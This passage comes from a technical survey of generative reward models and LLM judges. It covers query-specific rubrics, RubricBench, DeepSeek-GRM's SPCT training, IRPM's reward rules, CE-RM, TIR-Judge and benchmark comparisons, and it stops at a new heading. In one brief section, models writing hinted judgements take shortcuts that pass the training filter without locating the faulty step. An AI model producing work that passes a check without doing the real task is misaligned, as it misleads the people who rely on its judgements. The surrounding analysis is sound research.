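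*CriticGen* (2026) instead writes new criteria for each question-answer pair. Each criterion describes what each score from 0 to 5 would mean for that answer, so the criteria can target the mistakes the answer is likely to contain. This is useful for telling a writer what to fix, but using it to rank eight answers to one question has the problem that Hu and colleagues describe.

A compromise is to look at some example responses before choosing a shared list. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write several lists for a query and keeps the one that best separates good responses from bad. The model then adds criteria for flaws and requirements that the list missed, and removes shallow or misguided ones. On five benchmarks, scores from these lists agreed 9% more closely with scores from expert-written lists than the best competing method's scores did. This takes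 far more work per query than writing a single list, but the developer only has to do it once for each training query.

### Model-written criteria against human ones

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how much a judge gains from good criteria that contain no hint of the answer, a question DeepSeek's filter left open. They collected 1,147 pairs of responses from existing benchmarks, choosing hard cases, such as those where the worse response was much longer, better formatted or more confident in tone. For each query, two annotators independently wrote a list of yes-or-no checks without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer merged the lists. Each judge then chose between the two responses under three conditions: with no criteria, with its own criteria and with the human-written criteria.

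| Judge | No criteria | Self-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

All seven judges in the study scored between 22 and 28 points higher with human criteria than with criteria they wrote themselves. Scores were low overall because the researchers chose pairs of responses that mislead judges. The gap was no smaller for GPT-5.1 than for the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, though newer models may write better lists of criteria. Having the models write up to 32 lists for each query didn't close the gap either.

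The gap was widest on safety, where Gemini 3 Flash chose the right response 25.3% of the time with its own criteria and 91.3% with human ones. Safety makes up 7% of the benchmark, or about 80 pairs, but the difference is far too large to be chance. Zhang and colleagues explain that the human criteria stated when a response should refuse, which models rarely included in theirs.

Two of their examples show the same weakness on harmless queries. One user asked for Java code to convert SQL database queries to another format "to handle all the cases", which isn't realistic. The human-written list required the response to admit this. The model's list required particular programming libraries the user had never mentioned, and the judge preferred a program falsely described as covering every case. Another user asked what 120,000 would grow to in 30 years and gave no interest rate. The human-written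 list required the response to ask for the rate. The model's list tested the arithmetic instead, so the judge rejected the response that asked and accepted one that assumed 3%.

*ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests generated criteria against fixed limits on what the evidence supports. It also found that the criteria can favor answers that break those limits over honest ones.

Model-written lists contained 26% to 54% of the items on the human lists, depending on the method, and 54% to 76% of the items that models wrote matched nothing on the human lists. The items that models missed are more worrying than the ones they added, which Zhang and colleagues call hallucinations. That term is too strong, because a criterion can be reasonable even if the annotators left it out.

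Liu and colleagues reached a different conclusion after reading ten of DeepSeek-GRM's wrong judgements from each benchmark. They thought that most of the criteria were right, and that the model usually failed because it couldn't count, match patterns or draw on expert knowledge. The studies may disagree partly because DeepSeek-GRM was trained to write criteria, while the judges in the other study mostly worked from prompts. The method may also matter, because it is hard to notice what a list leaves out just by reading it. For example, a list of coding standards for the SQL converter looks fine until someone points out that the task is impossible. Replacing the list and measuring the change in accuracy is a stronger test.

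Both teams agree that good criteria alone don't ensure correct judgements. Even with lists of criteria written by people, most judges in *RubricBench* got at least 15% of the pairs wrong. One judge wrote that a response lacked the complete code that the list required, then chose it anyway because it explained the problem better.

Writing a list by hand for every training query would be expensive, so the practical alternative is a fixed list such as IRPM's. No experiment compares fixed and query-specific lists on the same trained model, but the published results for CE-RM and IRPM allow a rough comparison. CE-RM-4B scored 89.0% on RewardBench and 79.8% on RM-Bench. The 8-billion-parameter IRPM scored 85.7% and 77.9%, and the 14-billion-parameter version scored 86.3% and 80.3%. CE-RM did about as well or better with a smaller model, which is some evidence for query-specific criteria, but the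 two models also differ in training data and methods.

### Which kinds of query suit which model

If writing criteria lets a reward model adapt to the query, a generative model should do well on a wider range of queries than a scalar one. Liu and colleagues compared DeepSeek-GRM-27B with a scalar model trained from the same base model on almost the same preference data.

| Test | Scalar | DeepSeek-GRM |
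|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness, overall | 66.7% | 59.8% |
| – general knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 68.8% | 64.8% |
| – mathematics (MATH) | 73.2% | 68.8% |
| – graduate-level science (GPQA) | 56.8% | 55.6% |
| – code (MBPP-Plus) | 68.8% | 50.1% |
| – checkable instructions (IFEval) | 66.0% | 59.8% |
| PPE Preference | 68.3% | 64.7% |
| RMB helpfulness, lists | 64.0% | 62.3% |
| RMB helpfulness, pairs | 83.0% | 80.5% |
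| RMB harmlessness, lists | 33.6% | 57.0% |
| RMB harmlessness, pairs | 51.0% | 76.1% |

The scalar model did better than DeepSeek-GRM on every kind of checkable task. The gap was largest on code, where DeepSeek-GRM did no better than chance. Liu and colleagues suggest that scalar models pick up hidden features of correct reasoning, while a generative model has to work through the problem in writing and wasn't good enough at it.

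They also describe the scalar model as biased towards some domains, but its only clear failure in this table is on harmlessness, where its scores are close to chance. It was ahead on human preference and on helpfulness. (Its RewardBench result is unclear. The paper gives a total of 81.7%, but the four category scores average 87.1%, and DeepSeek-GRM's 86.0% lies between the two.)

DeepSeek-GRM's advantage on harmlessness probably doesn't come mainly from its criteria. On RMB as a whole, it scored 69.0% with criteria and 67.1% without them, while the scalar model scored 57.9%. A more likely reason is that a generative model can use what its base model already learned about dangerous requests, while the scalar model's new output layer had to learn this from preference data that may have contained few examples of such requests.

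The reference answers raised DeepSeek-GRM to 91.6% on PPE Correctness, but they didn't help equally on every task. With them it scored 97.5% on mathematics, 86.6% on code and 75.9% on IFEval. A maths problem usually has one final answer, so the model can check whether the response contains it. Many different texts can satisfy an instruction about format or length, so one correct example helps much less.

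Models from 2026 have closed the gap with DeepSeek's scalar model. On PPE Correctness, CE-RM-4B scored 69.7% and the 14-billion-parameter IRPM scored 70.7%, with one judgement per response and no reference answer. Both start from Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which are newer than the Gemma 2 model DeepSeek used. Song and colleagues also tested Qwen3-14B with IRPM's prompt but without its training, and it scored 66.1%, almost as high as DeepSeek's scalar model. Training therefore added 4.6 points, less than half of IRPM's lead over DeepSeek-GRM.

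### Fourteen subjects

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, compared scalar and generative models under more equal conditions. They trained both kinds from the same base models on questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 subjects including law, history, health and engineering. The trained models then picked the best of several solutions to new questions.

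Their generative model reads one solution, writes a check of the reasoning and ends with "Yes" or "No" to say whether the answer is correct. The score comes from the probabilities that the model assigns to those two words:

score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2, the score is 0.75. The researchers sampled ten checks of each solution and averaged the scores. For training, they had a larger model write the checks and kept only those with the right verdict.

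The generative model performed best overall and did not fall notably behind in any of the 14 subjects. It also beat the scalar model on mathematics, where DeepSeek had found the opposite. The base models probably explain much of this, since Lee and colleagues mostly used ones already trained to reason at length. They also trained the model only to decide whether an answer is right. DeepSeek-GRM's weakness on checkable questions in 2025 was therefore not a limit of generative models in general.

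The generative model took 0.0571 seconds per solution to reach this accuracy, more than 100 times as long as the scalar model, which took 0.0005 seconds.

The 14 subjects are also less varied than they sound, because every question is multiple choice with one correct answer. The prompt barely changes between subjects. It tells the model that it is a teacher of law or chemistry, for example, and asks it to check the solution step by step. The model writes no criteria because correctness is the only standard. The study is good evidence that written checks work across areas of knowledge, but it doesn't cover queries that call for different standards, such as a request for a poem and a question about safety.

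### What carries over between domains

A developer rarely has training data for every kind of query, so it matters whether a reward model trained in one domain works in another. Lee and colleagues tested how much their models relied on broad data by training each on a single subject and testing it on that subject. The scalar model did much worse than when trained on all 14 subjects. The generative model did only slightly worse, and in some subjects it improved. After training on MMLU-Pro alone, the generative model also did better than the scalar one on separate medical and legal exams.

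Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek found that training on mathematics data can help with queries unrelated to mathematics. They trained DeepSeek-GRM with and without the examples from MATH, a set of competition problems, and tested both versions on RewardBench.

| RewardBench category | 27B without MATH | 27B with MATH | 16B without MATH | 16B with MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 96.1% | 94.1% | 95.0% | 90.8% |
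| Chat Hard | 70.4% | 78.3% | 63.4% | 74.3% |
| Safety | 85.3% | 88.0% | 76.9% | 84.7% |
| Reasoning | 82.5% | 83.8% | 74.3% | 81.8% |

The largest gain at both sizes was on Chat Hard, not on reasoning. Many of the Chat Hard pairs include a polished response that doesn't do what the user asked, so practice at finding errors in convincing solutions may have taught the model to give less weight to polish. With the extra data, scores on the easier chat queries fell by 2.0 and 4.2 points.

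Tools have a similarly uneven effect. Hu and colleagues report that letting their model use tools while judging brought significant gains on mathematics, code and factual questions, but worse results on general chat. They give no figures for this, but their results table shows the same pattern in TIR-Judge-Zero-8B, a model that can run code while it judges. It scored 70.3% on PPE Correctness, slightly above CE-RM-4B's 69.7%. On RewardBench, where many queries are about chat or safety, it scored 81.4% against CE-RM-4B's 89.0%.

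## Training a model to score single responses

A developer training a model to score single responses would ideally have many responses with reliable scores from 1 to 10, but such data are scarce. *PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes absolute ratings as costly and noisy. One annotator might give a condolence letter a 7 and another a 5, even if both agree that it is better than a second letter. Most available data are therefore preference pairs, which record which of two responses is better without scoring either.

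Scalar reward models can learn from pairs of responses through the Bradley–Terry loss, which only needs the gap between two scores. A generative model can't use that loss directly, because ordinary training needs a smooth calculation from the weights to the score, and the model samples its score as text. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem. The model writes several judgements, a program rewards the ones with good scores, and training makes those more likely. The program still needs a rule for which scores are good when the label only records which of two responses is better. The methods below differ mainly in this rule.

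### Self-Principled Critique Tuning

DeepSeek-GRM's training method, Self-Principled Critique Tuning (SPCT), mostly avoids the difficulty by showing the model all the responses to a query at once. A program can then check whether the judgement gives the highest score to the response labelled best.

In the first stage, the model learns from written examples:

1. A larger model, DeepSeek-V2.5, reads a query and its responses, and writes criteria, a judgement and a score for each response. It does this three times.
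2. A program rejects every judgement that doesn't give the best response the highest score. A tie for first place counts as wrong.
3. The program also rejects queries for which all three judgements were right, because they are too easy.
4. The developers fine-tune Gemma 2 27B on the remaining judgements, together with general instruction data.

Suppose the third of three responses is the best. Scores of 7, 4 and 8 pass, and so do 4, 7 and 8, because the order of the other two doesn't matter. Scores of 8, 4 and 8 fail because the first response ties with the third.

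Liu and colleagues used 1,070K general instruction examples in this stage and only 186K judgements, a total they round down to 1,250K.

For some queries, DeepSeek-V2.5 rarely or never got the answer right in three attempts, so the filter would have removed many of the hardest cases. The researchers therefore also used hinted sampling, in which the prompt identifies the best response and the model writes one judgement. The program rejects that judgement only if its scores are still wrong.

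The drawback is that a model given the answer doesn't have to work it out. Liu and colleagues found that models sometimes took shortcuts when writing hinted judgements, especially on reasoning tasks. For example, a model might call the second of two maths solutions wrong without finding the faulty step. The judgement's scores would pass the filter, but it would be a poor example of how to check a solution.

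The second stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO on 237K examples from the same preference datasets, without the ones that a smaller chat model judged correctly three times out of three. DeepSeek-GRM writes four judgements for each example, and a program assigns the rewards:

reward = +1 if the best response has the highest score, and −1 otherwise

If three of the four judgements are right, GRPO turns the rewards into advantages of about +0.58 for each of those three and −1.73 for the wrong one. If all four are right or all four are wrong, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the example. The reward doesn't depend on the size of the gap between the two scores, so scores of 6 and 5 get the same reward as 9 and 2.

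SPCT uses a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model instead of a reward for correct formatting. Liu and colleagues tried four penalty strengths and found the strongest the most stable. When the penalty was too weak, the model tended to collapse on some kinds of query, such as the easier chat questions in RewardBench. The two training stages took 19.2 and 15.6 hours on 128 A100 GPUs.

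### What each part of SPCT contributed

The researchers removed parts of the training and measured average accuracy over four benchmarks.

| Training of DeepSeek-GRM-27B | Average |
|---|---|
| Both stages | 69.9% |
| Both stages, no judgements in fine-tuning | 68.7% |
| Fine-tuning only | 68.8% |
| Fine-tuning only, no hinted judgements | 68.0% |
| Fine-tuning only, no unhinted judgements | 67.4% |
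| Fine-tuning only, no judgements at all | 66.1% |
| Fine-tuning only, no general instruction data | 63.3% |

Reinforcement learning alone raised accuracy from 66.1% to 68.7%, and fine-tuning on example judgements alone raised it to 68.8%. Using both raised it to 69.9%, so the model learns some of the same things from both stages.

Removing the unhinted judgements lowered the score by 1.4 points, and removing the hinted ones lowered it by 0.8. Liu and colleagues suggest that the shortcuts made the hinted examples less useful. The hinted examples still helped, probably because they covered queries that the model couldn't judge without a hint.

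Removing the general instruction data caused the largest loss, 5.5 points. DeepSeek started from the pretrained version of Gemma 2, not the chat version, so without that data the model had to learn to follow prompts from the judgements alone. This probably explains much of the loss.

Liu and colleagues used the same method to train a model that names the better of two responses without scoring them. It averaged 67.8%, 2.1 points less than DeepSeek-GRM. They suggest that it may have done worse because it wasn't trained on single responses, but scoring each response may also have helped DeepSeek-GRM.

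DeepSeek-GRM's single-response training examples came only from questions with a checkable answer. Each was labelled 1 or 0, and the model received the reward only if its score matched the label exactly. Any ability to score a single response without a checkable answer, such as a condolence letter, must therefore carry over from training on several responses together.

### Comparing two groups of judgements

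Song and colleagues designed IRPM (Intergroup Relative Preference Modeling), which uses preference pairs to train a model to score each response on its own. The model judges the chosen and rejected responses separately, G times each, and IRPM then compares the two groups of scores. For example, a 7 for the chosen response is good if the rejected response usually gets a 5, but bad if the rejected response usually gets an 8.

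The method starts from the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the chosen response's chance of winning is the sigmoid of the gap between two fixed scores. Because a generative model's scores vary from run to run, Song and colleagues replace the fixed scores with random ones, s_c for the chosen response and s_r for the rejected one. The probability P that the chosen response wins becomes an average over all the scores the model might give, which the letter E (for expected value) indicates:

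P = E[sigmoid(s_c − s_r)]

Nobody can compute this average exactly, but G sampled scores for each response give an estimate. The program compares every chosen score with every rejected score, which makes G × G comparisons:

P ≈ (1/G²) · Σ_i Σ_j sigmoid(s_c,i − s_r,j)

The terms that involve the i-th judgement of the chosen response give that judgement its reward:

reward_i = (1/G) · Σ_j sigmoid(s_c,i − s_r,j)

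The average of these G rewards is the estimate of P. A judgement of the rejected response gets its reward in the same way, from the terms that involve its own score, so a lower score gives a higher reward.

This is the soft-probability rule. The researchers also tried simpler rules. The win-rate rule replaces the sigmoid with 1 if the chosen response's score is higher and 0 if it isn't. The mean rule compares each score with the average of the other group, using a margin δ:

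- A judgement of the chosen response gets +1 if its score is above the rejected group's mean plus δ, and −1 otherwise.
- A judgement of the rejected response gets +1 if its score is below the chosen group's mean minus δ, and −1 otherwise.

Suppose G is 4, the chosen response gets scores of 7, 8, 6 and 8, and the rejected response gets 7, 5, 6 and 6. The mean scores are 7.25 and 6.

| Response | Score | Soft-probability rule | Win-rate rule | Mean rule, margin 0 |
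|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 7 | 0.71 | 3/4 | +1 |
| Chosen | 8 | 0.86 | 1 | +1 |
| Chosen | 6 | 0.50 | 1/4 | −1 |
| Chosen | 8 | 0.86 | 1 | +1 |
| Rejected | 7 | 0.56 | 1/2 | +1 |
| Rejected | 5 | 0.88 | 1 | +1 |
| Rejected | 6 | 0.75 | 3/4 | +1 |
| Rejected | 6 | 0.75 | 3/4 | +1 |

IRPM runs GRPO's normalisation separately on each group, so it compares a judgement only with other judgements of the same response. Under the mean rule, the chosen response's 6 gets an advantage of −1.73 and becomes less likely. All four judgements of the rejected response get a reward of +1, so their advantages are zero and they provide no training signal, even though the rejected response's 7 equals one of the chosen response's scores and is higher than another. The win-rate rule uses this information, giving the 7 an advantage of −1.41 and the 5 an advantage of +1.41.

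A margin can also make the second group useful for training again. With a margin of 1, a rejected score must be below 6.25, so the 7 gets −1. The chosen response's scores must be above 7, so its own 7 now fails along with the 6.

### Why the soft-probability rule collapsed

Song and colleagues tested the rules on Qwen3-32B. The mean rule gave the best overall accuracy. All the rules improved on the untrained model except the soft-probability rule, which made training collapse even though it follows most directly from Bradley–Terry.

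The problem with the soft-probability rule is that it always rewards a larger gap between the scores, even when the order is already right. Suppose the rejected response gets 3 every time and the chosen response gets 8, 8, 8 and 9. Each 8 earns a reward of 0.9933 and the 9 earns 0.9975. These rewards differ by only 0.004, but GRPO divides by their standard deviation, which is also tiny. The 9 therefore gets an advantage of +1.73 and each 8 gets −0.58, the same as if the 9 had been the only correct judgement of the four.

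Training therefore keeps pushing the chosen response's scores up and the rejected response's scores down. The Bradley–Terry loss for scalar models also favours larger gaps, but its push weakens as the gap grows. GRPO's normalisation prevents this weakening. Under the win-rate and mean rules, all four judgements of the chosen response would get the same reward, so the push would stop.

The measurements fit this explanation. Under the soft-probability rule, scores for the same response varied more and more during training. Variance was second-highest under the win-rate rule and lowest under the mean rule and a similar rule based on the median. Another, more cautious rule compared each score with a confidence bound for the other group, but it gave positive rewards so rarely that the model had less to learn from.

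### Which pairs IRPM learned from

Song and colleagues trained on about 21,000 of the more than 40,000 pairs in HelpSteer3-Preference, a dataset in which human annotators recorded which response they preferred and how strongly. They left out very long pairs and those where one response was only slightly better. They set the margin to 0 when the annotators had called a response "better" and to 1 when they had called it "much better".

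The researchers tested these choices on an 8-billion-parameter model, using its average accuracy on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. Training with the weak preferences gave 70.7%, removing them gave 72.9%, and adding the margins gave 74.0%. A group size of 2 gave 71.6%, 4 gave 74.0%, and 8 gave 73.7%. The tests used only 350 pairs from JudgeBench, so the sampling error of each average is more than one point, and the gain from the margins may be chance. The evidence for removing weak preferences is somewhat stronger, and it makes sense that a label is less reliable when annotators could barely choose.

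### Training the criteria as well

IRPM's criteria are fixed, so its training only has to improve the judgements. CE-RM also writes a list of criteria for each query, and Hu and colleagues wanted to train both steps. Nobody has labelled the lists as good or bad, so the training rewards a list if judgements based on it put the two responses in the right order.

They first chose the training data, starting from a public set of about 80,000 preference pairs. They had Qwen3-4B, the small model they planned to train, score both responses in each pair several times. They kept about 29,000 pairs that it got right no more than 60% of the time, then sampled about 12,000 of these to balance the types of task.

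For each of those pairs, the much larger Qwen3-Max wrote three lists of criteria and judged each response three times under each list. The results provided data for two stages.

In the first stage, the small model learned from about 2,200 examples written by Qwen3-Max. These came only from pairs where every score for the chosen response was higher than every score for the rejected one, under all three lists. For each pair, the researchers took the list that gave the most consistent scores and the judgement with the middle score. They kept a judgement of only one of the two responses, so the model couldn't learn which response was better before reinforcement learning began.

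In the second stage, they used about 5,700 pairs and a looser filter, which required only one of the three lists to order all the scores correctly. For each pair, the model writes 4 lists of criteria. Under each list, it judges the chosen response twice and the rejected response twice, which makes 16 evaluations. The rewards are win rates:

- A list's reward is the share of the four possible comparisons under that list in which the chosen response scores higher.
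- An evaluation's reward is the share of the other response's two evaluations, under the same list, that it orders correctly. An evaluation in the wrong format gets 0.

Suppose the chosen response scores 8 and 6.5 under one list, and the rejected response scores 7 and 5. The chosen response wins three of the four comparisons, so the list earns 3/4. The evaluations that gave 8 and 5 each earn 1, and the ones that gave 6.5 and 7 each earn 1/2.

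GRPO then works on three groups: the 4 lists, the 8 evaluations of the chosen response, and the 8 evaluations of the rejected response. One weakness is that each group of evaluations mixes judgements based on different lists. A careful evaluation that followed a bad list may get a low reward, and GRPO will then treat it as worse than a careless one that followed a good list.

Hu and colleagues compared several ways of dividing up the sampling. The figures are average accuracy over five benchmarks.

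| Lists per pair | Evaluations of each response per list | Total outputs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 9 | 72.7% |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 74.1% |
| 4 | 1 | 12 | 73.6% |
| 2 | 4 | 18 | 74.4% |
| 3 | 3 | 21 | 75.3% |
| 4 | 2 | 20 | 77.4% |

With about 20 outputs per pair, more lists and fewer evaluations worked better. Hu and colleagues conclude that optimising the criteria matters more. But four lists with one evaluation each did slightly worse than two lists with two evaluations each. With only one evaluation of each response, a list's reward can only be 0 or 1, a very rough measure of its quality.

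The figure of 5,700 pairs understates how much computation the method needs. Qwen3-Max generated three lists and 18 judgements for each of 12,000 pairs, or about 250,000 outputs. The filter also selected pairs that the large model could judge and the small one often couldn't, so some of CE-RM's accuracy comes from Qwen3-Max's ability. CE-RM's data needs are therefore hard to compare with the 237K examples that DeepSeek used.

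### Simpler rewards and code execution

*J1* includes a pointwise model trained with a simpler reward. Training splits each pair of responses into two prompts with one response each, and both judgements earn 1 if the chosen response scores higher. This is easy to implement, but a judgement can be rewarded because of the score given in the other prompt. If the scores from the IRPM example are matched in order, with the chosen response's score first, the pairs are 7 and 7, 8 and 5, 6 and 6, and 8 and 6. The third and fourth judgements of the rejected response both give a 6, but the third earns 0 and the fourth earns 1. IRPM avoids this inconsistency by comparing each score with the whole opposite group.

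The model's 22,000 training pairs needed no human preference labels. For 5,000 maths problems, the rejected response was one with a wrong final answer. For 17,000 prompts from real chat users, a language model altered the prompt and answered the altered version, so the rejected response was fluent but answered a slightly different question.

PaTaRM uses almost the same reward as IRPM's mean rule. A judgement earns a reward if its score is on the correct side of the other group's mean. The formula also allows the reward to grow with the score's distance from that mean, though the collapse of IRPM's soft-probability rule suggests that this is risky. PaTaRM combines a fixed set of criteria with others specific to each query and response, so two responses to the same query may be judged by different criteria.

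Jian and colleagues also trained Bradley–Terry models on the same data and base models. With Qwen3-8B, the Bradley–Terry model scored higher than PaTaRM on RewardBench (86.3% to 84.3%) but much lower on RM-Bench (70.3% to 78.7%). PaTaRM's advantage on RM-Bench came from the hard comparisons, where the wrong response has the more attractive style. It scored 74.7% on these, against 56.2% for the Bradley–Terry model. On the easy comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model was slightly ahead, at 84.6% to 82.8%.

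The two models also chose the best of eight answers to each query. When Qwen3-4B wrote the answers, PaTaRM's choices won 20.0% of comparisons with a reference model and the scalar model's choices won 14.7%, hardly better than the 14.2% for a random choice. When GPT-4o-mini wrote them, both models' choices won about 59.9%.

In *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained TIR-Judge to write and run Python code while it judges. In one of their examples, each response had to be a letter to a friend, written entirely in capitals and containing the letter "o" at least 40 times. TIR-Judge used code to count 58 in the first response and 60 in the second, and found that the second wasn't all in capitals. Qwen3-8B, which hadn't had this training, counted without code, got 23 and 20, and chose the second response.

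The reward depends on whether the scores are in the right order, and on how the model used the tool:

reward = correct × (0.1 + 0.9 × clean)

"Correct" is 1 if the chosen response scores higher and 0 otherwise. "Clean" is 1 if the output has the right format and the model ran code at most three times, with no errors. On safety and general chat queries, the model gets full marks only if it runs no code. A correct judgement with an error in its code earns 0.1 instead of 1.

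One version of TIR-Judge first learned from about 10,000 judgements by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The other, TIR-Judge-Zero, learned without a teacher model. Xu and colleagues trained the base model with reinforcement learning and sampled four judgements per query from the trained model. They kept one correct judgement per query, preferring short ones with few tool calls, and fine-tuned the original base model on the kept judgements. They then ran reinforcement learning again and repeated the cycle. At 8 billion parameters, the two versions did about equally well, and at 4 billion TIR-Judge-Zero did better.

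Giving untrained Qwen3-8B the code tool lowered its pointwise accuracy on PPE Correctness from 61.1% to 56.7%. After training, TIR-Judge-Zero scored 70.3%. Compared with untrained Qwen3-8B, its accuracy rose from 64.2% to 88.0% on mathematics and from 57.4% to 77.8% on checkable instructions, but fell slightly on general knowledge and graduate-level science, where running code is less useful.

### Making pairs from single labels

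In *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) start from single responses with yes-or-no labels, such as whether the response contains a hallucination. They argue that these labels don't show the model which features of a response determine its label. Responses to different queries also differ in topic, length and style, so the model may learn to rely on those differences instead.

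For each labelled response, DeepSeek-V3.2 writes a similar response to the same query that should have the opposite label. DeepSeek-R1 then compares the two responses in both orders, and the program keeps the pair only if both verdicts agree with the intended labels. Qwen3-8B learns from the original examples and the new pairs together through ordinary fine-tuning. In use, it still judges one response at a time.

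The researchers trained a separate version for each of six criteria and measured macro-F1, a score that weights the "yes" and "no" classes equally.

| Training | Average macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 74.5% |
| Pairs only | 75.9% |
| Single responses only | 87.9% |
| Two separately trained models, merged | 86.6% |
| Single responses and pairs together | 90.4% |

Training on pairs alone barely improved the scoring of single responses, so learning to choose between two visible responses is a poor substitute for training to judge one. Adding the pairs to the single responses improved results by 2.5 points, but it also added more training examples and text from two stronger models, so the contrast within each pair may not explain the whole gain. The method also requires existing labels, and the experiments tested it only on narrow yes-or-no questions, not on rating overall quality from 1 to 10.

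### Results on shared benchmarks

Most of the general models have been tested on at least some of the same benchmarks. All the figures below are for one judgement per response, with each response scored on its own, except for DeepSeek-GRM, which was given both responses in a pair.

| Model | Base model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PPE Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B | Gemma 2 27B | 86.0% | – | – | 59.8% |
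| *J1*, pointwise | Llama 3.1 8B | – | – | 61.7% | 58.5% |
| IRPM | Llama 3.1 8B | 78.1% | 65.7% | 57.7% | 54.9% |
| IRPM | Qwen3-8B | 85.7% | 77.9% | 70.0% | 68.7% |
| PaTaRM | Qwen3-8B | 84.3% | 78.7% | – | – |
| TIR-Judge-Zero | Qwen3-8B | 81.4% | 76.3% | 67.5% | 70.3% |
| CE-RM-4B | Qwen3-4B | 89.0% | 79.8% | 73.7% | 69.7% |

*J1* counts a tie as half right when reporting results for its pointwise model, as Song and colleagues do for IRPM. Hu and colleagues list the same model at 53.8% on PPE Correctness and 57.7% on JudgeBench, but these figures count every tie as a mistake, which makes the model look weaker than it is.

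The base model matters at least as much as the training method. IRPM scored 7.6 to 13.8 points higher with Qwen3-8B as the base model than with Llama 3.1 8B. With the Llama model, the simpler reward in *J1* scored higher than IRPM on both benchmarks they share, though the training data also differed.

Song and colleagues report that IRPM raised the Llama model's overall score by 24.7 points, from 40.1% to 64.8%. Random scoring would get about 50%, so the 40.1% suggests that many of the untrained model's outputs had no usable score. Much of the gain may therefore come from learning the format. On Qwen3-8B, which didn't have this problem, the gain was 5.9 points.

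### Three kinds of reward model on the same data

Song and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training several models from Qwen3-32B on the same 21,000 pairs of responses. One used IRPM to score each response separately, another wrote a judgement comparing the two responses, and a third was a scalar Bradley–Terry model.

| Model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise generative | 84.3% | 71.1% | 77.7% |
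| Pointwise generative (IRPM) | 79.6% | 74.6% | 77.1% |
| Untrained Qwen3-32B, pointwise | 76.8% | 68.9% | 72.9% |
| Bradley–Terry | 74.3% | 68.9% | 71.6% |

On average, the pointwise model was only 0.6 points behind the pairwise one, but the gap varied by benchmark. The pairwise model led by 4.7 points on RM-Bench, which has about 1,300 queries, so that lead is unlikely to be due to chance. The pointwise model led by 3.5 points on JudgeBench, but with 350 pairs, the sampling error is about as large as the lead. Seeing both responses probably still helps, at least when they differ only subtly.

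TIR-Judge provides further evidence for this, because the same trained model can score a single response or compare two. The 8-billion-parameter TIR-Judge-Zero scored between 4.5 and 7.7 points higher on the four benchmarks above when it was given both responses together. The gap was about as large in Qwen3-8B without this training, so training on both formats hadn't removed it.

The pointwise model's 5.5-point lead over Bradley–Terry is more convincing, since it was ahead on both benchmarks. The scalar model also did no better than untrained Qwen3-32B given only IRPM's prompt. Jian and colleagues found the same on RM-Bench, where their scalar models scored below the untrained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. With this little data, scalar training seems to lose some of the ability the base model shows when it writes a judgement. A larger dataset might help the scalar model catch up, but doubling the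 data may not be enough. Song and colleagues cite earlier 70-billion-parameter models trained on the full HelpSteer3 dataset, where a generative model averaged 78.9% and a Bradley–Terry model 73.7%.

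## Ties, score scales and comparability between queries

The benchmarks in the last section only check whether the better response gets the higher score, but people tend to read more into a score of 7 out of 10 than a place in an order. It could support three claims, each stronger than the one before:

- **Ranking:** among responses to the same query, a higher score means a better response.
- **Equal gaps:** going from 5 to 6 is as big an improvement as going from 8 to 9.
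- **A common scale:** a letter that scores 7 is as good a response to its query as a Java function that scores 7 is to its own.

Best-of-N sampling only needs a ranking of the responses to a query, but GRPO also uses the gaps between their scores. If three responses score 9, 8 and 2, the middle one is above the group's mean, so training makes it more likely. If they score 9, 3 and 2, the middle one is below the mean, so training makes it less likely. A developer who keeps every response that scores 8 or more across thousands of queries needs scores that are comparable between queries.

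### What preference pairs can teach

A preference pair contains two responses to one query, so it can train a model to rank them, but it contains no information about how either compares with a response to another query. CE-RM's win-rate rewards, for example, would be the same whether the model gave two answers about a lease scores of 5 and 3, 7 and 5, or 9 and 1, so training does not favor any of these pairs of scores over the others.

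Under the Bradley–Terry loss for scalar models, a given gap between two scores stands for the same chance that people prefer the higher-scoring response, whatever the query. The gap reflects how reliably people prefer that response, not how much better it is, so a trivial improvement can produce a large gap. For example, almost everyone would prefer a letter without a spelling mistake to the same letter with one. The loss depends only on the gap, so the overall level of the scores for each query is arbitrary.

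IRPM's soft-probability rule would have used the size of score gaps to train a generative model, but it made training collapse. The margin for "much better" pairs restores some of this information. It requires a gap of more than one point but treats gaps of 1.5 and 6 the same.

Song and colleagues explain that IRPM works by encouraging scores that rank responses consistently for a fixed prompt, which follows from the reward. In the abstract, they also say that the scores are comparable across candidate sets. This is true when the sets answer the same query, because IRPM scores each response separately, but nothing in the reward supports comparing scores between different queries.

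The prompt makes scores somewhat more comparable between queries, because it describes the score bands in the same words for every query. A score between 6 and 8 means the response is mostly helpful and accurate, with minor issues in one or two dimensions. In one published example, IRPM gave 7.5 to a C++ function that works for typical inputs but may not compile everywhere, which fits that description. But the prompt doesn't define what counts as a minor issue in a C++ function or in a condolence letter. The model's standard may be stricter for one than for the other, and preference pairs can't correct that difference.

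DeepSeek-GRM's single-response training examples put different queries on one scale, but they fix only two values, one for a right answer to a checkable question and one for a wrong answer.

### How often scores tie

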